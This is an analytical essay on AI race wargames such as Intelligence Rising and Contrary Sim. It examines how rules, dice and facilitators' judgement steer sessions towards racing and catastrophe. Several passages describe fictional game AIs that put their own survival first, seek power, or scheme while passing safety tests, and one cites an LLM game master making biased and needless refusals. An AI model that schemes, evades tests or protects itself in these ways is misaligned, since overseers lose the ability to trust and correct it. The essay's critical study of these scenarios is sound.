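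Whether the fast pace of Intelligence Rising was manipulative depends on what players knew. In the ordinary sense of the word, manipulating people means influencing them by a method that relies on their not noticing it. The wargame designer Volko Ruhnke likes to teach with board games because players can see an expert's model on the table and compare it with their own view. Players of Intelligence Rising could see how fast the technology was advancing, but not that the designers expected slower progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they didn't intend at the time to convince players that the game's pace would prove accurate. But players in a game built by AI researchers could easily take the pace for the researchers' best guess unless somebody told them otherwise.

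According to Avin and colleagues, players were told in the debrief that the game's timeline was faster than the designers expected. They wrote this before any of the 43 games took place, and they do not mention telling players that the designers wanted to change their minds. A player who knows that the timeline is faster than the designers expect can adjust her forecast. If she also knows that they made it faster to change her forecast, she can ask whether they had good reason to want that.

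This looks like fairly mild persuasion. The designers wanted players to conclude only that progress *might* be faster than they expected, which was reasonable to believe. The designers also say they admitted the bias. Without the debrief, the same rule would have been manipulative.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had meant to exaggerate the speed of progress in the game, but they report, "to our chagrin", that it turned out to be surprisingly accurate. They are judging their own work, and in 2024 nobody had reached the top of the game's technology tree. But they can also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on every benchmark question that had come due.

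Being right later doesn't settle whether the designers treated players fairly in 2020. Someone who warns a friend of rain while privately expecting sunshine has misled the friend even if it rains. But if the designers have since come to expect the game's pace, a facilitator would now mislead players by telling them that the game runs faster than its designers expect.

### When it is fair to persuade through a game

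People who believe a danger is real have good reason to want a persuasive game. Dougherty's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* looks back at the pandemic exercises that national security professionals held before COVID-19. The games often anticipated what happened, including the obstacles governments would face, but they didn't prompt governments to prepare. Dougherty wants wargamers to tell better stories. An organizer who had refused on principle to persuade anyone about pandemics would deserve little credit.

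Most of what can go wrong involves secrecy. Some secrets are part of the game, as in the RAND exercise, where the facilitators had to withhold the attacker's identity at the start to see how players handle an unknown attacker. People who agree to play expect hidden facts in the story, but not hidden aims from the organizers.

Disclosing a game's aim beforehand would rarely spoil it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising could have said at the outset that AI would advance faster than the designers expected, and players would still have felt rushed. Designers might object, perhaps rightly, that players who have been warned are less involved and take less from the game. But designers use games because four hours of experience may persuade people more than words do, and if so, a few words in the debrief may not undo the effect. Late disclosure is much better than none, but the case for waiting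 is weaker when the game is more persuasive.

Taking part in a game doesn't necessarily show consent to its aims. A student whose course includes the game, or an employee whose manager booked it, may not have had much choice. And someone who agrees to explore the future of AI hasn't necessarily agreed to a session meant to change their mind about it.

Officials can usually turn down an invitation to play, but their beliefs affect more people. A mistaken idea about AI picked up from a game might lead a student to choose the wrong degree, but it might lead an official to change a law that affects millions of people who never played. The participants in the fourth run of the RAND exercise were all current and former officials, three of them at the most senior level.

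Officials also meet lobbyists often and can discount what they hear if they know the speaker is an advocate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that governments should assess whether stringent regulation is needed even before scientists agree or there is compelling evidence of harm. They also want governments to examine nationalising AI companies early, so that nobody has to improvise it. These may be good ideas, but officials should know before they play that the game's designers hold them.

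Paying clients complicate matters because they buy games that other people play. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises designers to work as closely as possible with sponsors on what the sponsors hope to learn. That is sensible for an exploratory game, but an AI company could commission a persuasive one that makes its rivals look reckless, and its staff might mistake the result for research.

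The facilitators of Intelligence Rising received a fixed rate for paid games, and often waived it, so no particular ending earned them more. But dramatic sessions probably bring more repeat business than dull ones. Smith and colleagues list the donors behind the RAND exercise and state that donors have no influence over the findings. Readers of their report can take this into account, and players would benefit from seeing the same information on the invitation.

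## How the rules of an AI race game produce racing and catastrophe

Players who want to know how a game is likely to end have to look at its rules, even if the invitation lists its donors. The designers of Intelligence Rising have made that unusually easy. In a table, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list events that kept recurring in their 43 games, and for most of them they name the rule or game piece they consider relevant. For example, players often deceive one another, and the table pairs this with the rule that lets teams act in secret. The table was meant to describe play, but it also helps readers work out which results the designers built in.

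Intelligence Rising's short player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, sets out the written rules. Each rule amounts to a claim about the world, and most rules push players towards racing. Several of the claims may well be true.

### Who sits at the table

The briefing offers four teams: the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. By choosing these teams, the designers in effect claim that two rival countries and their largest technology companies will decide what happens with AI. The teams also suggest who will side with whom. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese government and Chinese company teams spend most of their turns planning together around one table, although nobody tells them to. The US government team spends the early turns trying to win over the American companies. The facilitators mention the game's choice of teams alongside both observations.

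Before settling on four roles, Avin and colleagues tried many others in free-form games, including health services, weapons makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that players who neither did advanced AI research nor had the authority to regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. That is a sensible reason to drop those roles from a four-hour game. But the early games had hardly any rules, so a role's influence depended on what the facilitator let its player achieve. A facilitator who thought that street protests or a chip supplier's refusal could stop an AI company would have given those players more to do.

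A game designer who tried an early version of *The Endgame*, D. Scott Phoenix's AI game for about forty people, also worried that having only two states made their conflict a premise of the game. Phoenix had dropped his European team because its players found little to do, which left the United States and China. The designer wanted a group of major powers whose alliances could shift.

Some rules apply to only one team. In Intelligence Rising, the US team faces an election every two turns. The facilitator rolls a die, considers factors such as unemployment and foreign interference, and may give the team a new president, who often abandons the old strategy. The facilitators' table lists no equivalent for China, such as a succession struggle.

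Gruetzemacher and colleagues then report that China is typically more responsible and predictable than the United States, without linking this observation to any rule of the game. They may be right about the two countries, but a team that never has to roll to stay in office will look steadier than one that does. The election rule may therefore have contributed to the facilitators' growing acceptance of China winning, even if nobody intended that effect.

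### What counts as winning

A team can win Intelligence Rising by safely developing AGI or comprehensive AI services, the two technologies at the top of the tree. It can also win by getting one of its powers (soft, hard, cyber or budget) three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

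The collective loss discourages racing. It implies that an unsafe AI would harm its builder along with everyone else, so even a selfish player has a reason to be careful. The two ways of winning encourage racing. Only one team at a time can lead on cyber power by three points, so every team has a reason to build up its own and hold back the others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that big gaps in military or cyber power between the American and Chinese sides tend to destabilise the game, but the rules reward players for creating such gaps.

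The game also has no prize for second place. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. The facilitators list the victory conditions beside this event in their table, and they say elsewhere that running the games has made them much more worried about a real war over AI. Their worry may be justified, but a real government that came second would still have a country to run, which might make it less willing to risk a war.

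If the four teams sign a treaty on the first turn, keep it, and finish the game at peace without AGI, no team loses, but under the briefing's rules none wins either unless it is far ahead on one of its powers. Players who take their roles seriously might still be proud of the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before AGI has often prevented catastrophe in their games, though they call such caution perhaps less realistic. Players who choose to pause give up the chance to win by deploying AGI safely, unless the pause ends in time for them to do so.

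The designer who had tried *The Endgame* later planned a "megagame", a game for dozens of players in many teams, and published their reasoning about whether it should have win conditions. The designer thought a conventional target, such as controlling a certain share of the world's data centres, made no sense if superintelligence could kill everyone. One alternative was to give each faction its own detailed goal and have everyone else lose if the AI achieved its goal. Players would then have to contain the AI while looking for chances to sabotage one another.

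The other option was to have no win conditions and see what happened. This seemed more scientific to the designer, who nevertheless concluded that the game would be satisfying only if players had some way to win. That is a good reason when designing entertainment, but it has nothing to do with what governments want. If players of the finished game sabotage one another, they may be doing so because of win conditions that were added to make the game satisfying.

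A game can also have winners without giving every player a reason to race. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, has published the rules of an AI simulation in which each of five teams has its own goal. The American team has to maintain its lead in AI. The team representing Europe and its allies wins by preventing anyone from dominating and by establishing enforceable global rules, so at least one team wants the race to slow down and can propose a treaty as a way to win. The game is still hardly neutral, since the instructions include a warning that cooperation creates vulnerability.

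### The technology tree and the researchers

Because AGI and comprehensive AI services are already on the technology tree, players can see a route to the most powerful AI from the first turn. They don't know how long it will take, but they know it leads there. No branch of the tree represents the view that today's methods will stall well short of AGI.

Three sample cards in the briefing show what players get for advancing in technology. At the first level of language technology, a general language model gives a team one more unit of talent, the game's measure of research capacity. A product that completes a user's text adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Talent matters most for a race because teams use it to research the next technology. A team that gets ahead early can therefore extend its lead, and its rivals have to hurry before the gap becomes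 too wide.

According to Intelligence Rising's briefing, a team must assign all its talent every turn, either to research or to new products and capabilities. The rule makes some sense, because a company that gave its researchers no work would soon lose them. But it also means that AI will advance in almost any session, whether or not the players want it to.

Avin and colleagues noticed in their early structured games that players almost always put all the resources they had into pursuing more advanced technologies, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble. If those games had the same rule about talent, then the rules forced much of this pattern. Players could choose where to direct their effort, and some put it into safety research, but they couldn't choose to reduce it.

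Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to explore competition for it. They also hoped the resulting tension would make players more creative. Scarcity does create a dilemma about safety, and the dice odds indicate its size. A five or six on a six-sided die counts as a success, and each unit of talent adds a die. Under the simplifying assumption that a project needs one success, one die gives a 33% chance of finishing it in a turn, three dice give 70%, and six give 91%.

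A company that puts all six of its units of talent into the next technology has a 91% chance of getting it that turn. If it puts three into the technology and three into a safety project, it has only about a 50% chance of finishing both. The cautious company therefore falls behind a rival that has the same amount of talent but ignores safety.

Under this rule, players must always divide the same people between safety and speed. A designer who thought safer systems also sell better could print a safety card that adds a point of budget, and many of the same players would probably buy it early. In the game as it stands, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, companies heading for the most advanced AI either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it.

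### Companies that outpace governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising so that, unless governments act early, "companies will race ahead and generate concerns which states then need to deal with". In the next sentence, they report noticing that companies outpace governments in most games, and they present this as an insight for policymakers.

The designers had reasons for making regulators lag behind companies. Private companies were leading AI development, and the designers point out that regulators took many decades to catch up with cars and more than a decade to start regulating social media. A game in which regulators were always a step ahead would also need justification. But if the designers based the rule on the history of cars and social media, that history is the evidence for it, and the games can't add much evidence by repeating it.

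As the word "unless" implies, players had some control over the outcome. Governments could have acted early, but most didn't. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching AGI. The facilitators attributed this partly to players' difficulty in coming up with inventive policies. It is hard to say how much of the failure was the players' fault, though, because each government had only two policy actions for every two years of game time and the technology advanced faster than the designers expected.

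The stability score adds to the pressure on governments. In the facilitators' example, it starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI and hostile acts between the United States and China. At that rate it would reach zero two or three turns later, about when a session ends. Players can watch the world get worse on a single scale, at roughly the same pace as the technology advances.

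All the rewards on the briefing's three sample cards go to the team that develops the technology, while the damage lowers a score that everyone shares. A company's players can therefore gain from a harmful product as long as somebody else deals with the harm. If two companies each cause one new problem per turn, the US government team can deal with both, but then has no actions left for a treaty with China.

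This amounts to claiming that AI makes the world less stable unless someone intervenes. In the 2019 version, Avin and colleagues had a similar measure called "world chaos", which covered harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that hype about AI would distract governments from inequality and climate change. Designers who expected AI to make the world more stable, say by making energy cheap, could let some products improve the score. The same companies, developing at the same speed, would then appear to benefit their governments.

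### Secrets, treaties and the last turn

A team in Intelligence Rising can keep one of its two policy actions secret each turn and can also hide its research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that in most games, teams publicly condemn underhand tactics that they use in private. In their example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret.

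Each turn represents two years, so a rule that lets players keep a secret for one turn implies that a company can hide a major AI project from a government for that long. This is plausible for an algorithm but less so for a very large data centre. Secrecy can push even honest players towards racing, because a team that can't see what its rival is doing has to consider that it may already be behind.

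When players sign a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly, the facilitator may run what the designers call a defection check, secretly asking each party whether it will keep to the treaty or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put more effort into verification. Only a few games have had such an agreement, and in most of them at least one team with a lot of research capacity has cheated.

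It's reasonable to make players think about cheating, because governments think about it too. But some players might have kept the treaty only because breaking it hadn't occurred to them. The check introduces the idea in private and requires an immediate answer. If players had to answer the same question in front of the other teams, they might keep treaties much more often.

Treaties are also harder to enforce on the last turn. A company that breaks a treaty in the middle of a game can expect its rival to retaliate, but on the last turn the game ends before anybody can respond. If both companies expect cheating on the last turn, neither gains much from keeping the treaty on the turn before, so it may collapse even earlier. Game theorists call this reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning "backward induction".

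Players are told in the briefing that the game will last four to six rounds, so they don't know which round will be the last, but they do know what time the session ends. Often, more than one team reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn, and agreements drafted in a hurry near the end often collapse into cyberattacks or war within minutes. A real government that breaks a treaty in 2035 has to live with the consequences in 2036, but players don't, because the organizers have set a finishing time.

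No team in the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games and many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. But a team that waits on the last turn ends the game without the win it has spent four hours pursuing, and the written rules don't reward it for caution. The decision to deploy therefore doesn't show that players were careless, because careful players who saw that there was nothing left to wait for would also deploy.

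### The safety roll

When a team deploys its most advanced AI, a safety roll decides whether the system is safe. Each team that deploys rolls separately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that if any system is unsafe, the story "does not go well".

Suppose, for illustration, that each deployment has a 70% chance of being safe. With one deployer, 70% of games end well. With two, both systems have to be safe, so the chance falls to 49% (0.7 × 0.7). With three, it falls to about 34%. Each team is as careful as the single deployer, but the chance of a good ending has roughly halved. To match the single deployer's odds, each of the three teams would need a system with about an 89% chance of being safe.

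The arithmetic depends on two substantial claims about AI. With separate rolls, players learn nothing from one company's success about whether its rival's system will be safe, even if the two systems are nearly identical. If one failure spoils the ending, safe systems can't contain an unsafe one. Designers could reasonably reject either claim, and the results would change a lot. In practice, the odds also vary between sessions because facilitators differ in how they decide whether a system is safe.

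The safety roll makes racing dangerous, but cooperation doesn't remove the danger. The facilitators say that a dice roll is typically still needed to settle the ending even if the players agree to slow down until they are very confident that the AI is safe, and nobody cheats. With the illustrative odds, three in ten of these cooperative games would end in catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that leaving humanity's survival to the dice is "something that we should all find unacceptable". Few people would disagree, but the dice are in the game because the designers chose them to represent how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and to govern it. A player who leaves thinking that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives has learned what the designers believe. Playing the game can't show whether the companies really are gambling, because that depends on how well engineers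 can test a system before they deploy it.

### What waiting pays

Separate safety rolls make it dangerous for several teams to deploy. Why they deploy anyway depends on what each outcome is worth to them. A small example with two firms shows how much the designer's choices matter. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Intelligence Rising.

Each firm can deploy its AI or wait. If one deploys alone and the system is safe, that firm gets 10 points and its rival gets 2. If both deploy and both systems are safe, they share the market and get 5 each. If any system fails, both firms get 0. If both wait, each gets *w* points, a number the designer chooses.

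With the same 0.7 chance of safety, a firm that deploys alone can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, and its waiting rival can expect 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If both deploy, each can expect 0.49 × 5 = 2.45.

| | Firm B deploys | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A deploys** | A gets 2.45, B gets 2.45 | A gets 7, B gets 1.4 |
| **Firm A waits** | A gets 1.4, B gets 7 | A gets *w*, B gets *w* |

Suppose the designer sets *w* at 6. A then does better by deploying, whether B waits (7 points instead of 6) or deploys (2.45 instead of 1.4). B is in the same position, so both deploy and expect 2.45 each, instead of the 6 each they would get by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each make the best choice for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the debrief, players would probably conclude that companies can't resist a race.

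If the designer instead sets *w* at 8, A prefers to wait when B waits, because 8 is more than 7. Neither firm can gain by breaking the agreement, so mutual waiting is stable. Mutual deployment is also stable, since a firm that expects its rival to deploy still prefers 2.45 to 1.4. The firms now need to trust each other to wait, and players would probably leave the game discussing how to build that trust.

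The AI is equally dangerous in both versions, and the firms are equally selfish. The designer has changed only *w*, and whether the firms race depends on whether it is above or below 7. Intelligence Rising doesn't assign *w* a number, but its briefing describes no way to win by waiting, so a player who cares mainly about winning should treat *w* as very low, while one who cares mainly about the fate of the imaginary world may treat it as very high. If players race, the facilitators can't easily tell which kind of player they had.

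The zero for catastrophe is just as important, because it makes the end of the world only 2 points worse than coming second. If each firm instead loses 10 points in a failure, waiting is always better, even with *w* back at 6. If its rival waits, a firm gets 6 points by waiting and can expect 4 by deploying. If its rival deploys, it can expect −1.6 by waiting and −2.65 by deploying.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which two states can either race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be larger. The model also varies how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain it is that superintelligence is possible.

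Depending on these values, both states race, both pause, or each does what it expects the other to do. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind races to overtake it. A pause becomes more attractive the more a state fears catastrophe relative to losing the race, and the smaller the winner's advantage is. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, although they think the room for one is currently limited.

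They aren't neutral either. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They had about as much reason to conclude that a pause is rational as the designers of a race game have to produce a race. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed, but anyone who thinks 15% is too high can put a lower number into its model and see what changes. A player rolling a die can't do this, and may not know that the game assumes a probability at all.

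### A late start and a roll for the AI's goals

The AI Futures Project's exercise has fewer written rules, and its designers influence the ending mostly through how it begins. Adler explains that the AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so the danger arrives even if players research nothing. Players also join the story late. One session began about nine months before superintelligence, according to a player who took part in two.

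Starting the game late removes the years in which governments might have prepared, though the designers have a respectable reason for starting where their predictions run out. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising think that the best outcomes come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and then signing treaties with rigorous verification. Hardly any of that can be done in nine months. In the project's usual opening, China has also just stolen the American company's best AI, so the two governments start with a new reason to distrust each other.

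The person who plays the AI draws its goals at random, and they can be good, bad or mixed. Adler rolled the dice and got an AI that put its own survival first. The odds of that draw reflect how likely the designers think engineers are to get an AI's values right. If four faces of a six-sided die stood for bad goals, about two-thirds of sessions would start with an AI that had bad goals, before the human players had made any decisions.

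This is at least fairer to players than a safety roll on the last turn, because they have time to discover the AI's goals. In one of the two sessions, the American companies tested their AI, but they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The AI passed because it sought power while respecting some ethical limits.

The same two sessions differed in which government took the danger seriously. In one, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, everyone else behaved much as the players expected in real life, and the AIs won easily.

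The player attributes this to China having much less leverage than the United States. When the US government proposed the pause, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't win support for a counterproposal even from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the Americans. When China was the worried government, it had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and willing to take the risk. Two sessions are too few to establish much, and Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly. But the designers gave it only nine months to do so, when they could have given it five years.

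## The facilitator's unwritten rules

The printed rules determine only part of what happens in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that most decisions in the game are freeform policy actions, and that the stories rely on the facilitators' background knowledge.

In *Adjudication*, an article in the US Naval War College's journal, Downes-Martin (2013) divides the adjudicator's job into three decisions: what could happen as a result of the players' moves, which of those things did happen, and what to tell the players. He calls adjudicators "dominant players", who make up the rules during play from their own beliefs about how the world works, though wargamers like to think of them as impartial. If he is right, much of an open role-play's argument comes from the adjudicator's beliefs.

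This is a smaller problem in a game about tank battles, because adjudicators can use physics and statistics from past fighting to judge roughly what to expect. Downes-Martin contrasts this with information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict, for which there are almost no past cases. There are also no past cases of races to AGI.

### Four ways to decide

Suppose the US government team announces that it is taking over Microsoft's AI division. Mouat (2025) points out in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* that players need to know how an uncertain event turned out before they can decide what to do next.

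The simplest method is free judgement, in which the facilitator simply decides what happens, for example that Congress blocks the takeover. *Virtual paradox* (Brynen, 2020) describes this as one of two poles that emerged early in wargaming, the other being written rules, tables and charts. Prussian-style wargames of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow.

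The facilitator can also set a difficulty and let a player roll. One facilitator might ask for a five or six on a six-sided die, which gives the takeover a 33% chance. Another, who thinks presidents usually get their way, might ask for a three or more, which gives it a 67% chance. Players may attribute the result to luck, even though the second facilitator doubled the chance of a takeover by choosing a lower target.

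In a matrix game, the US team gives reasons why the takeover would work, and the other players give reasons why it wouldn't. In the version Mouat recommends for high-level policy games, everyone then estimates the odds privately, and they all reveal their estimates at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median becomes the chance of success. If five people say 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the takeover gets a 40% chance. This stops the facilitator from dominating, but in a room full of people who worry about AI races, the median will be one of their estimates.

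Finally, a language model can act as game master. It will rule on almost anything, but its rulings depend on its instructions and the assumptions it picked up in training. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a model that judged players' moves in a fantasy game. The model refused to let a female character explore a dungeon alone because she was a girl, but it allowed a male character to do so. It also refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical. Players can easily spot these assumptions, but they might not notice if a model assumed that the Chinese government always cheats, because that could pass for realism.

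*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measures how much the judging method matters when AI models are the judges. Epstein used 378 actions from nine games of an exercise run by the Long Game Project, with which he is affiliated. The players' moves were scripted and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the rulings could change an outcome. For example, a player who claims a 60% chance of success might need 9 or more on a twenty-sided die. If the judge thinks the claim is optimistic and raises the target to 12, a roll of 10 fails instead of succeeding.

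When the same model judged the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6% of outcomes if it could only adjust the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16% if it set the number itself. Epstein expected a judge to vary less when given a starting number, and he stresses that a consistent judge isn't necessarily right. The study is small, hasn't been peer reviewed, and doesn't cover human facilitators.

His other result may matter more for AI race games. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, and the number of successes moved by only 8. The success rate alone therefore shows little of the effect of changing adjudicators. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often it appeared. A role-play's ending can depend on even fewer rulings.

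### Taking over a company

Facilitators of Intelligence Rising make rulings using both free judgement and dice. In one ruling they describe, the US team has to pass extra checks to take over an American AI company. The facilitator may test the country's internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress, or set the government's soft power against the company's, to represent a legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention no such checks for China. In their example, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive advantage.

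If the US team passes its check half the time, half its attempted takeovers fail, while China's succeed. The facilitators then report that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often helps China. They also observe that China generally organises itself more successfully to develop safe AI, largely because its companies are the easiest to nationalise.

The games can't be evidence of this difference between the two countries, because the facilitators supplied it. The difference may still be real, since an American president does have to deal with Congress and the courts, and a facilitator who ignored them would be running a less realistic game. The table of recurring patterns lists a relevant rule for most entries but none for nationalisation, probably because the extra checks were never a printed rule. Facilitators also reportedly varied in how they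 resolved nationalisation, so the same US team might have succeeded with one facilitator and failed with another.

### Breakthroughs and safety

Several teams often deploy the most advanced AI on the final turn, after the last research breakthrough has become public. That breakthrough sometimes comes from one of the teams and sometimes from the facilitator, who introduces it as an independent discovery.

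The facilitator has good reasons to give every team the breakthrough. Scientists do make the same discovery independently, and a team far behind would otherwise have little to do at the end. But a company with a secure lead can spend a turn on safety without being overtaken, and sharing the breakthrough removes that lead. More teams then deploy, each with its own safety roll, so catastrophe becomes more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list "winners take all rather than winner takes all" as a recurring pattern, but they don't say how many of the breakthroughs came from the facilitator.

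Facilitators also differed in how they determined an advanced system's safety. Even if a team had bought every safety technology, a facilitator who thinks the problem is close to hopeless might require a roll of six, while an optimist might accept anything but a one. The team would have a 17% chance of a good ending with the first facilitator and an 83% chance with the second.

### Does asking invite defection?

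In the defection check, the facilitator secretly asks each party to a treaty whether it will comply. The check is optional, so the facilitator can decide whether players face the question.

The question gives players the idea of cheating and also saves them some effort. Without it, a team that wanted to cheat would have to think of a way to do it and might have to use one of its two policy actions.

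But players don't do everything the facilitator mentions. No team took up the facilitators' offer to delay deployment for safety reasons, and players thought of plenty of underhand tactics without prompting. The offer to delay isn't quite a fair comparison, though, because cheating on a treaty can help a team win and delaying on the last turn can't. So the question probably isn't the main reason treaties fail, but it may well persuade an undecided team to cheat.

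The facilitators' finding that at least one party usually defects is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose each of four parties has an 80% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. All four would keep it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so most treaties would have at least one defection even though each party usually keeps its word. If the facilitator asked again the next turn, with the same odds, only 17% of treaties would pass both checks.

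Epstein worries about a similar problem in tests of AI systems, where researchers can steer a system towards some behaviour and then report that the system "chose" it. He proposes that researchers show before the test that the system could behave differently. The facilitators could do the same by working out, before anyone plays, how a treaty could last until the end of the session. If they can't find a way, a treaty's collapse may reflect the game's design rather than the players' choices.

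### Designers, facilitators and authors

The three people who ran the 43 games also helped design Intelligence Rising and wrote the paper about it with a fourth author. They acknowledge that this meant "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also say that existing facilitators recruit new ones through professional networks, and that the three of them are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They ask readers to keep this in mind.

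As a precaution, the fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of the records of their own games. Each wrote down their answers separately before they all sorted the answers into groups. This would have kept one confident person from deciding what everybody remembered. But the three facilitators had been swapping lessons for years, so their reflections aren't independent, as they acknowledge. Saeri also couldn't determine what the players would have done under different rulings.

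Running the games can also reinforce a facilitator's own beliefs. These three facilitators say it made them much more worried about a war over AI. A facilitator who believes that the losing side in a race would attack, and could succeed, will tend to give such an attack good odds. After watching a dozen sessions end in such an attack, the facilitator may feel that experience has confirmed the belief.

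The designers recognised part of the problem early. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that results in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", which they tried to improve by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy. That would make facilitators better informed but do less to vary their assumptions, since they would all be reading research from the same field.

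Downes-Martin wants organizers to study adjudicators in the same way as players, recording who they are, what they believe about each team and what they are trying to get the teams to do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the facilitators' education and experience, but few people seem to go further. In Downes-Martin's own example, a 2009 wargame about nuclear deterrence, the players' beliefs were recorded but the adjudicators weren't analysed as players.

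### In defence of expert judgement

A fixed rule is also a judgement, made by a designer who didn't know what the players would propose. If a team offers to let foreign inspectors live inside its data centres, an expert can consider who would agree to this and what the inspectors would see, while a rule written years earlier may treat the offer like any other treaty. Naval War College staff, writing in War on the Rocks, make a related point about computers. They welcome more technology in wargames but deny that it necessarily makes the analysis more rigorous.

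Downes-Martin replies that nobody is an expert on a situation that has never occurred. He cites psychological research showing that experienced people are especially overconfident about events that involve chance. In wargames before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers discounted the possibility that American carriers would appear on their fleet's flank, as the carriers did in the battle. The officers knew a great deal about naval war, and their seniority made them harder to challenge.

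Downes-Martin asks why, if the organizers do have real experts, those experts aren't playing. He accepts one answer, that an expert can handle a side issue such as cyberwarfare realistically while the players concentrate on the main problem. The side issue may then take over the game.

Both sides have a point, because how far a facilitator's judgement can be trusted depends on the ruling. An expert on American politics can say something useful about whether Congress would accept a takeover of Microsoft's AI division, because Congress has a long record. Treaties are harder to judge, since there have been many arms agreements but none about AGI. The facilitator's estimate of whether a system that nobody has built is safe may be little better than a player's, yet that ruling decides whether humanity survives in the game. Downes-Martin's criticism is also aimed at games meant to discover something,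 so a facilitator who only wants to teach players how Congress works can reasonably rely on judgement.

### An AI game master with a borrowed scenario

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, written for a company retreat, leaves the rulings to an AI. In each of six rounds, five teams each secretly submit up to three actions in plain language. The AI game master processes them together, narrates what happens, and updates four private scores for each team. The team with the highest combined score wins, so the AI also decides who is ahead.

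The instructions promise "no dice" and "no luck". Epstein's results cast doubt on the second promise because his AI judges' rulings varied most often between runs when the judges could set the odds themselves. His figures come from a different kind of game, but a team in *Contrary Sim* could easily lose on a ruling that would have gone its way on another run.

The scenario comes from *AI 2027*, including the name of the leading company, OpenBrain. By the end of 2027, AI systems are making a year's progress every week, and the most advanced one turns out to be scheming against its creators. Contrary Research tells players, "This is the trajectory the world is on", but adds that their actions will change it.

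The AI Futures Project is more cautious about its own story than Contrary Research, which borrowed it. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the dice can give the AI good goals, but Contrary Research's version presents a scheming AI as part of the expected course of events. Players who haven't read the original have no way of knowing that Contrary Research turned a possibility into an assumption.

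An AI game master that works from this storyline will probably treat an uneventful 2027 as the outcome that needs explaining, even when nobody from the AI Futures Project is present. For example, if the American team spends a round on safety tests and the AI passes, the game master has to decide whether the AI is safe or only pretending to be, and the storyline suggests that it is pretending.

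## Are the outcomes evidence about the world?

A game master that suspects every well-behaved AI of pretending will run many sessions that end with a scheming AI. However many it runs, real AI systems won't become any more likely to scheme. The same complaint applies to human facilitators and printed rules. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. The builders expected racing and catastrophe before they built the game.
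2. They wrote rules that express this expectation.
3. The rules, more than the players, determine how a session ends.
4. So a session that ends in racing or catastrophe adds little evidence that either will happen in the real world.

The conclusion is only about whether the games add evidence. Someone who accepts the argument can still expect a race for reasons that don't come from the games.

### What the builders knew beforehand

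The builders expected a race, but that doesn't make them wrong. In 2019, the designers of Intelligence Rising saw top researchers gathering at the AI company DeepMind because other top researchers were already there. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the game's talent rule came from this observation. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic have since become serious rivals to DeepMind, which counts against a pure winner-takes-all picture, and that computing power now strongly influences who leads.

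The designers had real evidence, but they had it before anyone played. A reader who counts what happened at DeepMind as evidence, and then counts a game modelled on it as further support, is counting the same evidence twice.

Some rules, such as the small number of teams and the fixed finishing time, are there to make the game playable rather than to express a forecast. This makes the second step of the argument partly false, but it doesn't make the games much better as evidence. If a race depends on a rule that the designers chose for convenience, there is even less reason to expect it outside the game, because nobody believed the rule described the world.

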